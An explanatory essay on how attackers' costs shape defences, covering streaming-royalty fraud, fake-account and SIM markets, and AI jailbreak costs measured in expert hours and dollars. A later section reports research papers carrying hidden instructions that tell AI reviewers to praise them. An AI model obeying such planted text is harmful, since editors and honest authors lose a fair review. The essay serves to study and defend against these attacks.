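Attackers can profit directly from music streaming by uploading songs, having bots play them, and collecting the royalties. Platforms pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for real musicians, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks attract only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts the fraudulent share of streams across Deezer's whole catalog at 8%.

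The two rates are not quite comparable. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer removed AI-generated songs from its playlists and recommendations to see how many people chose to play them. This excluded people who would have heard the songs by chance, which raises the fraudulent share of the remaining streams. But honest listening would have to be about 65 times higher to bring the rate down from 85% to 8%, so the removal probably explains only part of the gap.

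Most of the fraud on Deezer involves music that isn't AI-generated. If AI-generated songs get at most 3% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, their fraudulent streams make up at most 2.6% of all streams. This is less than a third of the 8% that Deezer considers fraudulent.

Deezer withholds royalties for any manipulated streams it detects, which should make uploading less attractive. Yet daily uploads of AI-generated tracks have grown ninefold from the 10,000 that Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports for January 2025. Attackers who weigh costs could still produce this growth. If a song costs almost nothing to make, a small chance of payment is enough to justify the upload, and the same song can earn money on other services. Some of the growth may also come from better detection or from hobbyists. Deezer infers from the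 fraudulent streams that fraud is the main purpose of the uploads, but those streams aren't evidence of why people upload songs that no human or bot plays.

The basic model gives every agent a fixed benefit v from success, but the royalty pool is limited, so each fraudster's income per stream falls as others join in. According to Vorobeychik, few researchers have studied this kind of competition among agents.

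### Attackers who are not in it for the money

The election figures could also count against a profit-based model. Prices rose because some buyers were willing to pay more for accounts, and they probably didn't expect to earn the money back. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge research, says Russia has invested heavily in information warfare on Telegram.

A defender can estimate what a fraudulent loan is worth to a thief, but not what an election is worth to a government, so the defender cannot calculate the price at which the government would stop. Costs still limit how much the government can do. At the average prices above, $10,000 buys 100,000 British verifications but only about 2,000 Japanese ones. Kireev and colleagues study an attacker with a fixed budget and an attacker who wants a profit. The government is more like the first, but the defender has to guess its budget.

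Market data also give a biased picture of attackers as a group. Anton Dek, Roozenbeek's co-lead, says that state actors are hard to see because they often use their own infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some of the work. People who shop for accounts on public websites are the attackers most likely to care about price, so a defender who learns about attackers only from these markets may conclude that all attackers care about it.

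### One discovery, many users

The cost function in strategic classification charges each agent separately, as if everybody had to work out their own way past the classifier. In practice, one person can find a method and others can copy it. If finding it costs F, using it costs m, and n people share the expense, each pays

$$\frac{F}{n}+m$$

Suppose admission is worth 1 to each applicant, finding a flaw in the school's test costs 20, and using the flaw costs 0.05. No applicant would look for the flaw alone. But if 22 applicants split the cost of finding it, each pays 0.96 in total and gains slightly, and with 1,000 applicants each pays 0.07. If the finder posts the method online for free, everyone else pays only 0.05. A school that compares the cost of discovery with one applicant's gain will expect no manipulation, even though every applicant may end up using the flaw. It needs to compare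 that cost with the combined gain of everyone who could use the method. The scam artist with 30 SIM cards could justify months of testing for the same reason, since one discovery worked on many loans.

Maleki and colleagues calculate how much this sharing matters for phone verification, using prices from the Google study. A code that verified one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could verify several accounts. They assume five accounts per card, because 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers that supported at least five. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, added about half a cent per account.

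Buying a separate code for each of 60 accounts costs $8.74. Using twelve shared SIM cards instead costs $5.38 at the higher card price and $2.02 at the lower one. A defender who multiplies the price of one account by 60 therefore overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

| Change | Extra cost to an attacker with 60 accounts | Extra cost to an honest user with one |
|---|---|---|
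| Raise the cost specific to each account by $0.01 | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| Raise the price of a code by $0.01 | $0 | $0.01 |
| Raise the price of a SIM card by $0.01 | $0.12 | $0 |
| Allow only four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 |
| Allow only three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

*Effect of five interventions when a SIM card costs $0.42, from Maleki and colleagues.*

More expensive codes hurt only honest users, because attackers buy SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number removes the advantage of sharing a card among accounts, since a $0.42 card then costs $0.14 per account, the same as a code. The limit also hurts people with a good reason to keep more than three accounts on one number, which the table leaves out.

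The prices are more than a decade old, and the calculation covers only one service. According to Dek, one SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms, so the real saving could be much larger.

Defenders sometimes make sharing easier for unrelated reasons. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, relies on volunteers' servers and limits how many can run from one internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted to run a quarter of the servers that help users find hidden websites would have needed 469 addresses before the change and 118 after it. By their calculation, the attack became 8% to 72% cheaper, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a server. They have no evidence that anyone took advantage of the change.

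### When last year's costs are too high

A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about ten euros would buy roughly 90,000 fake views of a social media post or 200 fake comments. A comment therefore cost 450 times as much as a view, probably in part because somebody had to write it, which a language model can now do for almost nothing.

Security tests give a more systematic measure of how quickly AI is taking over skilled work. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated how long various hacking tasks would take a human expert, then looked for the length of task that AI models could complete half the time without help. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The Decoder describes a harder test from 2026, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that the institute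 thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two out of ten attempts. That success rate would not much hinder an attacker who can run the model again after a failure.

These tests measure ability, not cost, and breaking into a network is a different task from fooling a classifier. An experiment like the Kenyan one, run with and without AI tools, would measure cost directly. But a fall in costs doesn't have to be large to matter. If a new tool halves the cost of raising a score, the school's applicants can add 0.4 to their scores instead of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.70, everyone who started above 0.30 now gets in, and the error rate rises from zero to 20%, the same as if the school had not accounted for manipulation.

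AI will lower some costs faster than others. It can write comments and generate songs, but it can't produce a SIM card, and Roozenbeek calls fake accounts' dependence on phone numbers a "choke point". Laws can also raise costs. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, although some continued to operate from Russia and sell verifications for other countries. A defender who has to rely on old cost estimates should probably trust those based on scarce goods or legal restrictions more than those based on time and skill.

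### Expert hours as a measure of cost

Companies that offer AI models try to stop them from helping with dangerous requests, such as questions about making weapons. Getting around these safeguards is called jailbreaking. The safeguards work much like a classifier that must accept harmless requests and reject harmful ones. Researchers have begun to measure how many hours of expert work it takes to defeat them.

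The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. The time also depended on the request, with about five hours needed for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Among recent models from different companies, Davies puts the range at roughly 30 minutes to five hours. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

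These results show that defenders can make attacks much more expensive even while attackers' tools improve. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the increased expense to companies' investment in safeguards.

Others express the cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For the two most secure models, the testers found no method that worked across such requests for less than an estimated $14,000. An attacker with a better method than those they tried might spend less.

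The hours or dollars spent finding an attack method are a poor guide to the cost of each use. Seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, but if 1,000 people use the result, that is $1.40 each. The figures also leave out how long a method lasts before the company notices and blocks it, which determines how many people can use it. Skilled testers may be much faster than the people a company is worried about, though a beginner who can copy a published method doesn't need the skill. Human hours may also stop being a useful unit, since the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack in February 2026 that works against the best-defended systems.

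The largest omission is how much the attacker stands to gain. Seven hours of work would probably deter someone who is curious or bored, but it is a minor inconvenience for someone who has spent months planning to build a weapon.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Sometimes the goal and the payoff are obvious, but the cost of manipulation is close to zero. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The instructions, formatted so that human readers would overlook them, told any AI reviewing the paper to be favorable. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules, but an instruction to praise the paper would also have helped get it accepted.

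An author needs only a minute to add a sentence with instructions for an AI reviewer, and a publication can help their career for years. If effort were the only deterrent, every author who knew the trick would use it, and an AI reviewer that followed such instructions would be useless for telling good papers from bad. Raising the standard for acceptance wouldn't help, because the instruction works as well for a terrible paper as for a mediocre one.

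Authors do risk getting caught, because their names are on their papers and editors can easily search for hidden text once they know about it. An audit therefore suits this case much better than a stricter threshold. A newspaper's search can't show how common the practice was, so it is unclear how many authors were already holding back out of honesty or caution.

### Where a cost-based model fits

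A cost-based model is most useful when the decision maker knows what attackers want. A streaming service knows that fraudsters want royalties, so it can ignore attacks that make popular songs look unpopular. It can also estimate what an attack is worth to the fraudsters, which is much harder for a platform facing a foreign government. If the attackers' goal is uncertain but there are only a few possibilities, strategic training can prepare for several at once.

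Attackers should also have to pay for each use. If every fake account needs its own phone number, an attacker can afford fewer accounts when numbers become more expensive. But making a discovery more expensive only delays the first attack if all attackers can then reuse it, so the defender also needs a way to limit copying or make the discovery obsolete.

Repeated dealings help because an attacker who wants to come back has something to lose. A lender can refuse a second loan, and a journal can reject an author's later papers. Repeated dealings also let the decision maker see how people respond and correct its estimates of their costs, which matters more if AI is changing those costs from year to year.

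Finally, a single success should do only limited damage, because strategic classification minimizes the average number of errors, which makes sense when errors are small and roughly equal. A filter that stops 99.9% of a million spam messages lets through 1,000, and their recipients delete them. But if even one of a million requests for help with a weapon could lead to mass deaths, deterring most attackers is not enough. The defender then has reason to return to the worst-case assumption for those requests, even if that means refusing some harmless ones.
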